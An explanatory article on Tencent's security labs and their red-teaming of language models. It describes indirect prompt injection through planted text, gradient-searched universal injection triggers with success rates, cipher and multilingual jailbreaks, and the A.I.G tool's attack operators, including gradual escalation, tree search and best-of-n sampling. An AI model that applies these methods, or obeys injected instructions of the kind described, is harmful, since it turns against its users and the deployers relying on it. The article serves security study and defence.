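# Tencent's red-teaming of large language models and its model-security reports since 2023

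## The labs, the documents and the terms

Tencent, the Shenzhen company behind the messaging services WeChat and QQ, builds large language models and also attacks them. A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to generate more text. Its developers then train it further to answer helpfully and refuse certain requests. Since 2023, several of Tencent's security labs have looked for ways to get around that further training and to hijack the software that companies build on such models. They publish their findings as open-source tools, technical articles and longer reports, some written with Chinese universities. The labs have different specialties, but their documents share terms that are hard to translate precisely into English.

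### The labs

Zhuque Lab does most of the testing. According to the lab's *About Us*, Tencent set it up in 2019 inside its Security Platform Department. It works on the security of language models and the agents that run on them, the use of AI in security work, and the detection of AI-generated text and images. It maintains A.I.G (AI-Infra-Guard), an open-source platform for testing AI systems. The lab says it has helped NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft fix serious flaws, and cites their public thanks.

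Xuanwu Lab is older and came to AI from vulnerability research, the search for software flaws that an intruder could use. It worked mainly on web applications and mobile phones. Benincasa (2024), in *From Vegas to Chengdu*, a study of China's hacking contests for ETH Zürich, describes it as Tencent's first security research laboratory, founded in 2014. Between 2017 and 2020 it reported more zero-days (flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) to Microsoft and Apple than any other Tencent team. One of Tencent Xuanwu Lab's older posts analyses a flaw in Adobe's PDF reader that an incomplete fix had left open for six years, and another examines the privacy apps of the five largest Android phone makers. Xuanwu belongs to Tencent Security, whose research division is a joint laboratory that Tencent created in Shenzhen in 2016. Benincasa estimates that the joint laboratory contains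 between seven and ten labs.

Tencent Keen Security Lab grew out of the prize-winning Keen Team in January 2016. It is also part of Tencent Security and studies operating systems, cloud computing and connected devices. Tencent Research Institute, the company's policy think tank, released the 2024 safety and ethics report. Its head, Si Xiao, is a Tencent vice-president, according to the editorial board listing in Tencent's *2024大模型十大趋势* (2024), a report on trends in large models.

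According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, Keen and Xuanwu built their reputation through hacking contests and bug bounties, the rewards that software makers pay for reported flaws. The labs kept a routine from that work, in which a researcher finds a flaw, shows that it can be exploited, tells the maker and then publishes. Xuanwu followed these steps in January 2026 with a flaw in an extension for ComfyUI, a tool for building AI workflows. The flaw let an intruder take over the computer without an account. This kind of work proves that a weakness exists, but measuring how common it is, or how often an attack on it succeeds, takes a test with many trials. Tencent's documents contain both kinds of work.

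### The terms, through one example

Suppose a company offers an assistant that summarises documents. The developer has instructed it to keep to five sentences and stay polite. A user uploads the minutes of a meeting and asks for a summary. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the minutes as one run of text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish the parts it should follow from the parts it should only summarise.

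A **jailbreak** is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a model may refuse to write a meeting summary that ridicules a colleague, but may comply when the user presents the same request as a scene in a comedy. Shen (2026), in *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布*, reported on a test of 38 models with 313 high-risk questions about science and technology. Plain requests succeeded 7.6% of the time, while requests wrapped in an invented scenario succeeded 51.3% of the time.

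**Prompt injection** is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. In the direct form, the user types the injection. For example, a user might get a tool built to summarise meeting minutes to write a limerick instead. In the indirect form, the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, and need not use the tool at all. Somebody might add a line to the minutes, perhaps in white type on a white page, telling any model that reads the file to finish with a recipe for pancakes. A user who asks for a summary then gets a recipe at the end of it and may have no idea why. Direct injection and jailbreaks overlap, since a user can first override the developer's instructions and then ask for forbidden material. Indirect injection is easier to distinguish from a jailbreak because the user is the victim.

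A stray recipe does little damage as long as the assistant can only write. An **agent** is a language model that plans steps and acts through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. If the summariser can also open the company's files and send messages, the hidden line could make it forward the minutes to an outsider. Jiashuo Liang and Guancheng Li of Tencent Xuanwu Lab described the same escalation in August 2025, in which a person asks an assistant for help with some code and the assistant starts to run an attacker's commands on that person's computer. Security researchers call this remote code execution. In February 2026, their colleague Tianchu Chen wrote about the shift of control behind this, from programming assistants that completed code a person was writing to newer ones that plan the task, choose the software components and execute commands themselves.

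Agents get their abilities largely from add-ons, and two kinds recur in Tencent's work. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. An agent skill is an installable package of instructions and code. The summariser might use an MCP server to access email and a skill to lay out minutes in the company's preferred format. Both contain text that the model reads, so an attacker can hide instructions in either, just as in the minutes.

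**Red teaming** means attacking a system with permission, to find its weaknesses before others do. A red team testing the summariser might plant hidden lines in 200 documents, ask for a summary of each and count the summaries that contain a recipe. If 30 do, the attack success rate is 15%. The rate depends on how the team defines success. A tester who also counts summaries that merely mention the hidden line will report a higher rate for the same model.

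A **guardrail** is a separate filter, often a smaller model, that checks what goes into or comes out of the main one. Here it could scan the minutes for sentences that address a machine, or compare the finished summary with the minutes and hold back anything that has no basis in them. It may miss a reworded line, and it may block the harmless minutes of a meeting about prompt injection. Tencent runs its own filters. In a speech reported by Zhao (2026) in *腾讯朱殿君：模型能力越强，安全责任越重*, Tencent vice-president Zhu Dianjun described a "firewall" that inspects the inputs and outputs of applications built on large models.

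### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. Safety means that a system does no harm, and security means that it withstands attackers. The summariser has a safety problem if it invents a decision that nobody took at the meeting, and a security problem if an attacker can take control of it by hiding a line in the minutes.

Translators of Tencent's 2024 report had to choose between "safety" and "security", and they chose differently. ChinAI's *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (2024) introduced the report to many English readers. Its author, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, used "Security" in the headline but gave the report's title as "Large Model Safety and Ethics Research Report 2024" in the list of links. One week later, Ding (2024), in *Tencent Res. Institute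 Tackles Value Alignment*, listed it under "Security and Ethics". English-language news coverage by Anderson (2024), in *Tencent Report*, had used "Safety". When Ding later covered a report from CAICT, a state research institute under the industry ministry, he used both words, separated by a slash, in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

Chinese publishers also have to choose between "safety" and "security" when they translate *anquan* in an English title. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT's *Foundation Model Safety Research Report* (2024) uses "Safety", but its preface covers instruction injection and cheaper cyberattacks, which are security matters, alongside the false statements that models produce unprompted. The preface divides the subject into the *anquan* of the model itself and the use of models to strengthen *anquan* elsewhere. The second part concerns the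 defence of computer networks, so *anquan* can only mean security there.

Zhu Dianjun's speech at a forum on AI governance in Jinan in September 2026 shows how broadly the word can be used. As Zhao reported it, Zhu discussed prompt injection, stolen computing power and unauthorised access to Tencent's systems together with platforms that filter "content risks". Those risks fall under content safety, the requirement that a model's output contain nothing illegal or prohibited. Zhu is also Tencent's editor-in-chief, so the mixture is perhaps unsurprising. English versions of Chinese texts often translate the term as "content security", as the financial technology company Ant Group did in AntTech's *2024 Generative Large Model Security Assessment White Paper Released* (2024). A reader who takes "security" literally will expect such a document to cover hacking, when it contains rules about speech.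 The risks it lists are therefore a better guide to its subject than its English title.

### What a white paper is worth

Companies, industry associations and state institutes in China regularly publish white papers (白皮书) on AI. They use the label loosely. For example, CAICT lists its *人工智能风险治理报告* (*AI Risk Governance Report*, 2024) among the white papers on its website.

Usually the organisation that wants the paper starts the project, recruits the contributors and keeps the copyright. Alibaba Cloud compiled its 2024 report with CAICT and some thirty other organisations, and owns the text jointly with CAICT. CSA Greater China, the regional branch of an industry association called the Cloud Security Alliance, published *AI 可信度分析* (2024), a white paper on the trustworthiness of AI. It assembled a project team with twelve experts, twelve editors and twenty checkers, and thanked contributing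 companies, China Telecom first among them. CAICT wrote its risk report alone and said it aimed to offer solutions to the AI industry. Launches commonly take place at conferences. Ant Group presented its white paper at a data conference in 2024, together with a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry.

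The partners seldom write down why they sign, but some of the reasons are easy to guess. A university gets access to industrial systems and cases that it could not study alone, and a state institute learns what companies can do before it has to write rules for them. The company can claim to speak for more than itself. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT, for example, present their report as the consensus of experts in the field. Familiarity helps too. Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University have run a hacking contest together for years, and Benincasa describes a joint team of Keen Lab and three universities, including Zhejiang University, that won the contest at DEF CON, the Las Vegas hacker convention, in 2020. A Zhejiang University lab and a school of Tsinghua University were among the partners in Tencent's 2024 report.

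White papers are not binding, though their contributors may be similar to those of a national standard. The model developer DeepSeek, Tsinghua University and the Third Research Institute, which also signed Ant Group's paper, were among the drafters of a generative AI standard translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Standards of this kind come from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, and officials can check a company's product against them. Officials can't enforce a white paper, but it may show where opinion among companies and institutes is heading, especially if civil servants helped write it. The 2025 CAICT report that ChinAI covered had four authors, two of them from ministries.

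A white paper also does not go through peer review, in which a journal or conference picks referees who have no part in the work. CSA Greater China's twenty checkers belonged to the project they were checking. The lack of independent review matters most for numbers, because the publisher often has something to promote. The test of 38 models that Shen reported came from Dongbi, a data company, and Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, and it used Dongbi's own literature database to judge whether the models' answers were reliable. Zhuque Lab's surveys of risky software also rely on scans with its own tool, A.I.G. The figures may still be right, but an outsider can trust them only as far as the lab discloses how it got them. Zhuque Lab also publishes at peer-reviewed conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR, and a result there carries more weight than the same claim in a lab article.

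### The documents

Tencent Xuanwu Lab and Tencent Zhuque Lab date the articles on their websites, so readers can put their work on models and agents in chronological order. Xuanwu also writes about using AI to find flaws in ordinary software, which is a separate subject. The AI Threat Matrix on Zhuque Lab's site is an older kind of document, a catalogue of attacks. *What's Inside Tencent's AI Security Attack Matrix?* describes how a Tencent team collected thousands of papers and real incidents for the matrix and spent six months revising it.

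| Date | Title (in English) | Tencent unit | Outside partners | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | AI Threat Matrix | Zhuque Lab | None named | Catalogue of attacks |
| 5 December 2023 | A Privacy Protection Scheme for Large Models on the User's Device | Xuanwu Lab | None named | Technical article |
| January 2024 | Large Model Safety (or Security) and Ethics Research Report 2024 | Tencent Research Institute, Zhuque Lab and the team behind Hunyuan, Tencent's own model | A Tsinghua University school and a Zhejiang University lab | Joint research report |
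| 6 August 2025 | Xuanwu Reveals at Black Hat a New Method of Hijacking Agents for Remote Code Execution | Xuanwu Lab | None named | Technical article on a conference talk |
| 4 September 2025 | Time for an AI Health Check? | Zhuque Lab | None named | Tool announcement |
| 25 September 2025 | Top 10 MCP Vulnerabilities of 2025 | Zhuque Lab | None named | Survey from scans |
| 6 January 2026 | Notice of a Remote Code Execution Risk in ComfyUI-Manager | Xuanwu Lab | None named | Vulnerability notice |
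| 23 January 2026 | When AI Learns to Backstab | Zhuque Lab | None named | Technical article |
| 2 February 2026 | AI Web Crawler Security White Paper | Xuanwu Lab | None named | White paper |
| 18 February 2026 | Local Deployment of DeepSeek Carries Risks! | Zhuque Lab | None named | Technical article |
| 28 February 2026 | Ghost Dependencies | Xuanwu Lab | None named | Technical article |
| 24 April 2026 | We Scanned 50,000 Skills | Zhuque Lab | None named | Survey from scans |
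| 29 June 2026 | A.I.G Releases Agent Security Drill Skill | Zhuque Lab | None named | Tool announcement |

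## The 2024 safety and ethics report and other joint documents

Tencent published the *Large Model Safety and Ethics Research Report 2024* (大模型安全与伦理研究报告2024) on 29 January 2024. Its subtitle translates roughly as "leading large-model innovation with responsible AI". Policy researchers, a lab that attacks models, a team that builds one and the two university partners are all named on it, which may explain why it covers both stolen source code and human values. ChinAI's headline credited the report to Tencent Research Institute, while at least one Chinese citation lists Zhuque Lab first, but neither shows who wrote which part.

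### Protecting the model and the service around it

Much of the report's security advice concerns the software and machines around a model. According to Anderson, Tencent stresses protecting a model's source code and other assets, the development cycle, and developers' working environments. An intruder who gets into one of those environments could copy the code or quietly alter it. Training the model to refuse harmful requests would not prevent this, because the intruder does not need to send the model a request.

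Tencent recommends strengthening four parts of a service before launch: the client side, the link layer, the service layer and the infrastructure. In the meeting summariser, the client is the app on the user's phone, and the link is the connection that carries the minutes to the company's servers. The service layer is the software that receives the request and passes it to the model, and the infrastructure is the machines it all runs on. A weakness in any of them could expose the minutes even if the model worked perfectly.

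After launch, the advice covers the web pages, interfaces, apps and mini-programs (small applications that run inside WeChat) that outsiders can reach. Most of it would be familiar to anyone who protects an online bank, but it still matters for AI products. For example, an intruder could exploit the ComfyUI flaw that Xuanwu Lab later reported without manipulating a model. In this part of the report, *anquan* clearly means security.

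Anderson lists data security, privacy breaches and resistance to attacks among the unsolved problems, and reports a call for models that can withstand adversarial tactics, meaning inputs designed to make them go wrong. Jailbreaks and prompt injection both fit that description.

Anderson presents nearly all of these measures as advice, and gives no attack success rate, count of flaws or comparison of a system before and after a fix. His account is therefore good evidence of what Tencent thought developers should do in early 2024, but weak evidence that Tencent had done it itself. The report also proposes developing a model of AI's overall safety risks and a systematic way to evaluate them. Zhuque Lab's later testing tools fit the second proposal, although the lab may well have built them without it.

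### The OWASP list

ChinAI notes that Tencent's report highlighted a foreign catalogue of attacks on language models. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its list of common flaws in web applications, published this similar list of ten in 2023 for applications built on language models.

Prompt injection is first on the 2023 list. Two other entries, poisoned training data and weaknesses in the supply chain of third-party components and datasets, concern what goes into a model before anyone uses it. Attackers can also overload a model with computationally heavy requests, extract sensitive information from it or steal the model itself.

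Three more entries concern the connection between a model and other software. A developer may pass a model's output to another program without checking it, or write a plugin that accepts unsafe input. The third problem, which OWASP calls "excessive agency", is a system having more permissions or independence than its task requires, such as the summariser that can also send email. The remaining entry, overreliance, covers people who trust a model's wrong answers. It is a safety problem because it needs no attacker, whereas most of the list concerns security.

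Tencent's use of the list shows which dangers it recognised, but not how well its own products resisted them.

Jeffrey Ding drew a different lesson from it: when he found the same list in CAICT's 2025 report, he recalled the Tencent report and gave the overlap as an example of how closely Chinese scholars and policymakers follow AI governance abroad. CAICT had also cited JailbreakRadar, a working paper from CISPA, a German information security research centre. Shared citations are good evidence that people read the same work but weaker evidence that they agree about priorities, since an institute can borrow a list of technical flaws and still put content safety first.

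### Value alignment

The report's other main subject is value alignment, the attempt to make an AI system's behaviour and objectives fit human values, preferences, ethical principles and intentions. Ding put this subject in the headline of the second of his two newsletter issues on the report.

The definition is broad, and its parts can conflict. For example, a user may want a meeting summary that humiliates a colleague. A model that writes it respects the user's intention and preference but probably breaks an ethical principle. Developers have to decide which should take priority, whatever training method they use.

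Anderson names four approaches from the report:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and developers use those comparisons to train the model towards the kind of answer that people prefer. Refusals can come from this process, if the people doing the comparing favour a refusal over a harmful answer.
- Scalable oversight, which deals with work that people cannot easily judge unaided. A reviewer might use a second model to look for errors in a long program, for instance, before deciding whether the first model did well.
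- Intervention in the training data. Developers remove or add material before the model learns from it.
- Explainable AI, in which researchers try to find out why a system produced a particular output. An explanation may reveal a problem that good answers had hidden.

These methods come from safety research, but they also affect security. Better alignment training can make jailbreaks harder, but it does less against indirect prompt injection. The line that asks for a pancake recipe is harmless, so even a well-aligned model might follow it as a reasonable request. The developer also has to limit whose instructions the model obeys and what the model can do.

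Tencent argues that people need value alignment to trust AI systems and work with them safely. Anderson repeats the argument approvingly and calls the report a substantial contribution to AI governance. He offers no criticism and does not compare the four approaches, so his praise is weak evidence that any of them worked on Hunyuan.

### SecBench and other joint work

SecBench, a benchmark from Tencent, tests language models on cybersecurity knowledge. A high score does not mean that a model is hard to attack. A model might define prompt injection correctly and list the usual defences, then follow an instruction hidden in the next document it is asked to summarise. Defining the attack depends on learned facts, while resisting it depends on treating the document's text as material to summarise, even when that text looks like an instruction.

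An attacker has little to gain from a small summariser that knows almost nothing about cybersecurity and has no access to email or other files. If its developer replaced it with a more knowledgeable model and connected that model to the company's systems, the benchmark score would rise, and the danger might too. A model that can explain a security flaw to a defender may also be able to explain it to an intruder.

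SecBench therefore concerns the use of models to strengthen security elsewhere, which Alibaba Cloud and CAICT separate from the security of the models themselves. They base their case for that use on models' ability to reason and organise tasks, which a test of knowledge covers only in part. A company that wants a model to help its security staff could reasonably look at SecBench scores, but it would still need to test the finished assistant by attacking it before giving it access to anything important.

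Three Tencent employees are also listed among the contributors to *发展负责任的生成式人工智能* (*Developing Responsible Generative AI*), a report from the World Internet Conference's working group on AI. The other contributors include people from Tsinghua University, CAICT, Huawei, Ant Group, IBM, Intel and the University of Münster in Germany. With so many organisations involved, the report is a poor guide to Tencent's own view of model security. The 2024 report is a better guide, because Tencent's teams led it and worked with only two outside partners.

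## Attack research by Xuanwu Lab, Zhuque Lab and Tencent AI Lab

Tencent Xuanwu Lab has published little about attacks on language models themselves. Between January 2023 and July 2026, it posted one article about prompt injection on its website and none about jailbreaks. The article accompanied a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, and the research behind it dates from November 2024. Most of the lab's other AI work concerns the software around models, or uses models to find flaws in ordinary programs.

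### A reusable trigger for prompt injection

In *Universal and Context-Independent Triggers for Precise Control of LLM Outputs*, Liang, Li and Yu (2024) looked for text that would make a model output exactly what an attacker chose, whatever surrounded that text. An attacker who hides a line in meeting minutes, for example, does not know what instructions the summariser's developer wrote, so a line that works on one assistant may fail on another. The output needs to be exact when another program reads it, because a misplaced bracket can stop that program from acting on it.

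Their injection consists of a payload between two triggers. The payload is the text that the attacker wants the model to output, copied in full. The triggers are fixed strings that make the model drop its task and repeat the payload. The team found them by automated search, using a score called a loss to measure how far each candidate was from working:

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the whole input, including the injection, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the payload, and p is the probability the model assigns to a given token coming next. The loss is zero if the model is certain to reproduce the payload, and it rises as that becomes less likely.

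The search lowers the loss by swapping tokens in the triggers. Testing every possible swap would take too long, so the team used the gradient, which is calculated from the model's weights, to estimate which swaps would help. They then measured the actual loss for a random selection of the promising swaps and kept the best triggers for the next round. An attacker needs the weights to calculate the gradient, so the search only works directly on models whose weights are public.

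To make the triggers general, the team trained the same triggers to work across 5,000 ordinary instructions from public datasets. For each instruction, they inserted the injection at a random point in the user's text and set a new target answer, which could be wrong, irrelevant or taken from another conversation. Half of the data used JSON, a structured data format.

The output of Alibaba's Qwen-2 7B matched the payload exactly on 67.8% of 800 fresh examples, compared with 54.1% for Meta's Llama-3.1 8B. The team made a separate pair of triggers for each model, then tried both pairs on related models without further training. For comparison, they used a plain handwritten instruction to ignore everything else and output the payload.

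| Model | Exact matches, handwritten instruction | Exact matches, trained triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 7B (triggers trained here) | 11.8% | 67.8% |
| Qwen-2 57B | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 5.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 13.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 10.5% | 44.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B (triggers trained here) | 11.9% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 6.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | 11.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 12.8% | 41.4% |
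| Llama-3.2 3B | 11.0% | 13.3% |

The Qwen triggers kept most of their effect on the next version of the model but lost most of it on larger models of the same generation. The Llama triggers, however, worked better on the 70B version of Llama-3 than on the 8B version, so size alone does not explain the pattern. Liang and colleagues suggest that related models may share training data or inherit some of their weights, but they did not test either explanation.

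In one test case, a user asked for a database query to retrieve customers' contact details, and the injection made the model write a command that would erase the customers' last names. The damage depends on whether the application only displays that output or acts on it. The experiments measured the model's text without a complete agent attached, so they are strong evidence that an injection can control the output but weaker evidence that it can control a working product. The Black Hat article extended the argument to running commands on a user's computer.

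The team withheld the working triggers and reported no response from Alibaba or Meta. It is unclear what would have fixed the problem. A developer could train a model to resist one pair of triggers, but an attacker with the new weights could presumably search for another. A guardrail might catch the triggers, but the experiments did not include one. Both main test models were small and date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to today's strongest models.

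### Attacks on the software around models

In *AI Web Crawler Security White Paper*, Li and Wang studied the browsers that AI services run on their own servers to read web pages. They list prompt injection among five risks but give no success rate for it. Their four case studies cover attacks on the browser itself.

In the first case, an AI search product opened only approved websites, but one approved search site redirected the browser to a page that the researchers controlled. A second product's screenshot feature trusted links from the product's own domain, so the researchers used the product's reading and sharing features to place their code on that domain. A third removed one kind of script from web pages but missed other ways to run code. The fourth would not open the researchers' page, but three days later a background crawler that the product's documentation did not mention fetched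 it.

All four products used outdated browsers with publicly known flaws. The researchers took control of the server in three cases. In the screenshot case, the browser's sandbox (a barrier between the browser and the rest of the machine) appeared to be on, but the researchers could still reach internal data from the cloud service. Li and Wang report that the affected products together serve more than a billion users. The case descriptions do not name the products or give any vendor's response, so outsiders cannot check whether the flaws remain. Xuanwu did name the product in its notice about the ComfyUI extension, and the maker has since released a patch.

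A coding agent can also put its user at risk without any malicious instruction. Chen (2026), in *Ghost Dependencies*, found that an unnamed coding model often chose outdated software components and sometimes invented component names. With unusual requests, such as one for a component to improve a website's visual effects, the rate of invented names reached 40%. An attacker who guesses such a name can register it in a public repository and wait for agents to install the attacker's component.

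Chen registered a package under one of the invented names, with no executable code, and counted more than 500 downloads in 20 days, excluding automatic copying between servers. Unused packages in the repository had far fewer. The count suggests that other people's projects were requesting the package, but it cannot show how many requests came from coding agents. The 40% figure is harder to interpret because Chen does not give the number of trials and describes it as the highest rate in his test scenarios. He offers a plug-in that checks components before an agent installs them. His test was neither a jailbreak nor a prompt injection, since the user's request was harmless and nobody had tampered with the input.

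Much of Xuanwu's remaining work uses language models for defence or for finding flaws. In December 2023 the lab proposed a way for a user's device to remove private information from prompts, and in January 2024 it described a system that helps security staff analyse alerts. The lab says its Atuin AI system later solved 1,265 of 1,506 tasks on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. The security company Straiker listed a Black Hat talk for August 2026 in which two Xuanwu researchers would present an automated system that had found more than 100 flaws in Chrome and Android.

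### Zhuque Lab's papers and disclosed flaws

Tencent Zhuque Lab says in its profile that it has presented or published research at Black Hat, DEF CON, ICLR, CVPR, NeurIPS and ACL. The profile gives no titles or co-authors, so it does not show which papers attack language models or which universities took part. Some of the research probably concerns other subjects, since CVPR is a computer vision conference.

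The lab's list of disclosed flaws is more specific. Of the ten that Tencent Zhuque Lab dates between 16 August and 4 December 2025, five are in the Linux kernel and one is in gnark, a cryptography library. The other four are in AI software:

- vLLM, a program for running language models, had a flaw that let an attacker make the server send requests to addresses of the attacker's choosing. It affected versions before 0.11.0.
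- LLaMA Factory, a tool for further training of models, had a similar flaw in its chat interface, along with another that exposed files on the server. Both affected versions up to 0.9.3.
- NVIDIA's NeMo had a flaw in a component that retrieves information, and NVIDIA's Isaac Lab had one in the way it read configuration files.

None of these is a jailbreak or a prompt injection. The list is also an imperfect record of who found what, because Tencent Xuanwu Lab credits the gnark flaw to its own automated system.

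Zhuque Lab also measures models' behaviour, mainly through the attack library in A.I.G and through agent tests such as the 14,560 runs on DeepSeek Harness that it announced on its *Vghost* page.

### Why safety training can miss a familiar request

Tencent AI Lab is a machine-learning research group separate from the company's security labs. Two 2023 studies involving its researchers examined a weakness in which a model may refuse a request in plain English but answer the same request in another form.

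The usual explanation is that safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the training before it. The earlier training may include dozens of languages, Morse code and computer encodings, while safety training uses far fewer examples, most of them in ordinary language. The model can therefore learn to read a form of writing without learning to refuse harmful requests in it.

In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (2023), researchers used ciphers to test whether a model would give unsafe answers. They assigned the model a role, showed it a few enciphered examples of unsafe conversation and then sent an enciphered request. The tests covered 11 areas of safety in English and Chinese. With some ciphers, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers almost every time in several of those areas.

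Less capable models could be safer simply because they could not process encoded prompts. The researchers also tried several other models, including Claude 2, Llama 2 and Falcon. Only Claude 2 could hold a conversation in ASCII, the numerical codes computers use for letters, and none could use the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. This inability is not evidence of good safety training, and a more capable successor might lose the protection.

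The cipher was only part of the attack. Replacing the unsafe examples with safe ones reduced the rate of unsafe answers more than removing the examples did. The researchers also tried SelfCipher, which told the model to use a cipher but contained only ordinary language. It outperformed the real ciphers in almost all cases. Unfamiliar writing cannot explain that result, so the role and the examples probably account for much of it.

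*All Languages Matter* (2023) examined a similar question about human languages, testing four models in ten languages on 14 kinds of safety problem. All four gave more unsafe answers in other languages than in English. Changing the prompt cut ChatGPT's share of unsafe answers to non-English questions from 19.1% to 9.7%. This is mainly a safety problem, since an ordinary question may get a less careful answer in Bengali than in English.

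Developers can add known ciphers and more languages to safety training, but they cannot add every code someone might invent. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024), Huang, Li and Tang taught newer models randomly generated codes during the conversation. They found that more capable models were more vulnerable, as one would expect from the 2023 cipher study. The invented scenarios that sharply raised the success rate in the 2026 test of 38 models also change the form of a request, but they use plain language instead of code.

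### Fixed flaws and measured rates

For a security lab, one working attack can be a complete result. If a researcher can make vLLM's server contact an address it should not reach, the server has a flaw, even if the attack took fifty attempts. The developers can then fix the code, and users can check whether their version is affected. The number of flaws found in a product is a poor measure of its overall danger, because it depends partly on how hard people have looked.

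The Tencent AI Lab studies compared rates of unsafe answers across models, ciphers and languages, because one unsafe answer from GPT-4 would have added little to what researchers already knew. A rate can reveal a weakness shared by a whole group of models, but it does not show how to fix it, and an average can make a serious risk look small. The Qwen triggers worked on the 72B model only about one time in eight, but that may be enough for an attacker who can plant them in thousands of web pages.

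The success rates in Xuanwu's trigger research depend heavily on how success is defined. Of the plain-text answers from Llama-3.1 8B, 53.4% matched the payload exactly. The figure rises to 82.2% if the count includes answers that began with the payload, or something very close to it, and then continued. The cipher study counted unsafe answers, whatever their wording, so Xuanwu's 67.8% and the cipher study's near-100% rates cannot show which attack is more effective. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, found that definitions, assumptions about the attacker and evaluation methods vary widely across the field.

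## How Zhuque Lab measures resistance to jailbreaks

A.I.G, Zhuque Lab's open-source testing platform, includes a test that measures how often jailbreak attempts on a model succeed. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026), the lab's technical report, describes it as the test for the model itself, the deepest of the platform's four layers. The lab measures a rate because a model may refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth.

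The lab built its test by extending DeepTeam, an open-source red-teaming framework, and took many of the attack methods from published research. Yang and colleagues claim no new attack or benchmark, and say the tool is valuable because it combines so many attacks and datasets.

### One run of the test

In each run, a simulator model writes or rewrites attacks on the model being tested (the target), and an LLM judge decides whether each attack succeeded. The user chooses a type of harm, an attack operator (a reusable method for turning a plain harmful request into an attack) and a measure of success.

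Suppose a company wants to know whether the model behind its meeting summariser can be made to write abuse. It chooses toxicity as the harm, role play as the operator and the general jailbreak judge as the measure. A.I.G takes a prompt from a dataset, perhaps a request for a message humiliating a colleague. The simulator turns the request into a scene with characters and checks that the new version keeps the harmful purpose. Without this check, a rewrite might lose the harmful part, and the test would count the target's harmless reply as resistance. A.I.G then sends the rewritten prompt to the target and passes the exchange to the judge for a verdict.

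A.I.G repeats this for the other prompts and operators. It reports a success rate for each combination of harm and attack, and an overall safety score. For every attempt, it also records the original prompt, the rewritten one, the target's answer and the verdict. In *AI-Infra-Guard*, a review of the tool, Cankurt writes that the interface shows both versions of the prompt next to the answer, so people can check individual cases.

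These records are probably more useful to a developer than the score. Tencent's *Time for an AI Health Check?*, the lab's September 2025 announcement of the tool, recommends using them to strengthen the model and train its guardrails. They also give anyone who obtains them a set of attacks that work on the tested model. A.I.G has no login system, and Tencent's *A.I.G*, the project's introductory page, warns users not to run it on a public network.

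Users can add their own harms, operators and measures as plug-ins. A.I.G checks that a plug-in has the right structure but not that its code is safe to run.

### The attack operators

Some operators are fixed text transforms, which change a prompt by rule without using a model. They cost nothing to run and always produce the same output for a given prompt, so another lab can repeat the attack exactly. About seventy of them encode or disguise the text, for example with ciphers, unusual scripts or invisible characters. These exploit the fact that safety training mostly uses ordinary text, a weakness that Tencent AI Lab's cipher study examined in 2023. As in that study, a low success rate may only mean that the model cannot read the disguised text.

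Other disguises work on larger pieces of text. Operators can split words apart or break Chinese characters into their components, which has no close equivalent in English. They can also hide the request in the first letters of a poem's lines, in a riddle or in computer code. Users can apply several disguises to the same prompt.

A second class of operator uses the simulator to rewrite the request, for instance as a role play, a mathematical problem or a text in several languages. These attacks cost money and can vary from run to run. The result also depends on the simulator, since a stronger one may write more convincing attacks. Two companies using different simulators could therefore test the same model with the same prompts and get different rates.

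Multi-turn operators make repeated attempts, and A.I.G has several ways of searching for one that works:

- Gradual escalation starts with an innocuous question and moves towards the harmful request over a limited number of turns. If the target refuses, the operator backtracks to an earlier point in the conversation and tries a different continuation.
- Tree search explores several candidate prompts at once. The judge scores them, and the search continues from the most promising until a time limit. A slow target may therefore face fewer attempts and look more resistant than a fast one.
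- Repeated sampling, known as best-of-n, makes many random variants of one prompt by changing the word order, capital letters and individual characters. It stops at the first variant that the target does not refuse.

Repeated sampling can turn a rare failure into a likely one. If each variant succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. Real attempts are not fully independent, because the variants share the same request, but a company that expects determined attackers should pay more attention to the probability of success over many attempts than to the probability for a single attempt. Best-of-n results also need to be checked by a judge, because an answer that is not a refusal may still be confused or harmless.

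Yang and colleagues count more than 26 operators in the library. The encoding family alone contains about seventy transforms, so the total depends on whether one counts families or individual transforms. The total is a poor measure of how thorough a test is, since two similar ciphers may reveal the same weakness.

### The prompts

The technical report lists sixteen datasets with about 7,248 prompts in total.

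| Dataset | Prompts | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| cnsafe | 3,030 | 41.8% |
| safebench | 2,300 | 31.7% |
| advbench | 520 | 7.2% |
| unethical-behavior | 200 | 2.8% |
| JailBench-Tiny | 133 | 1.8% |
| misinformation | 123 | 1.7% |
| JADE-db-v3.0 | 122 | 1.7% |
| CBRN-weapon | 116 | 1.6% |
| copyright-violation | 100 | 1.4% |
| cyberattack | 100 | 1.4% |
| violent | 99 | 1.4% |
| privacy | 99 | 1.4% |
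| non-violent-illegal | 99 | 1.4% |
| HarmfulEvalBenchmark | 91 | 1.3% |
| ChatGPT-Jailbreak | 60 | 0.8% |
| JailbreakPrompts-Tiny | 56 | 0.8% |
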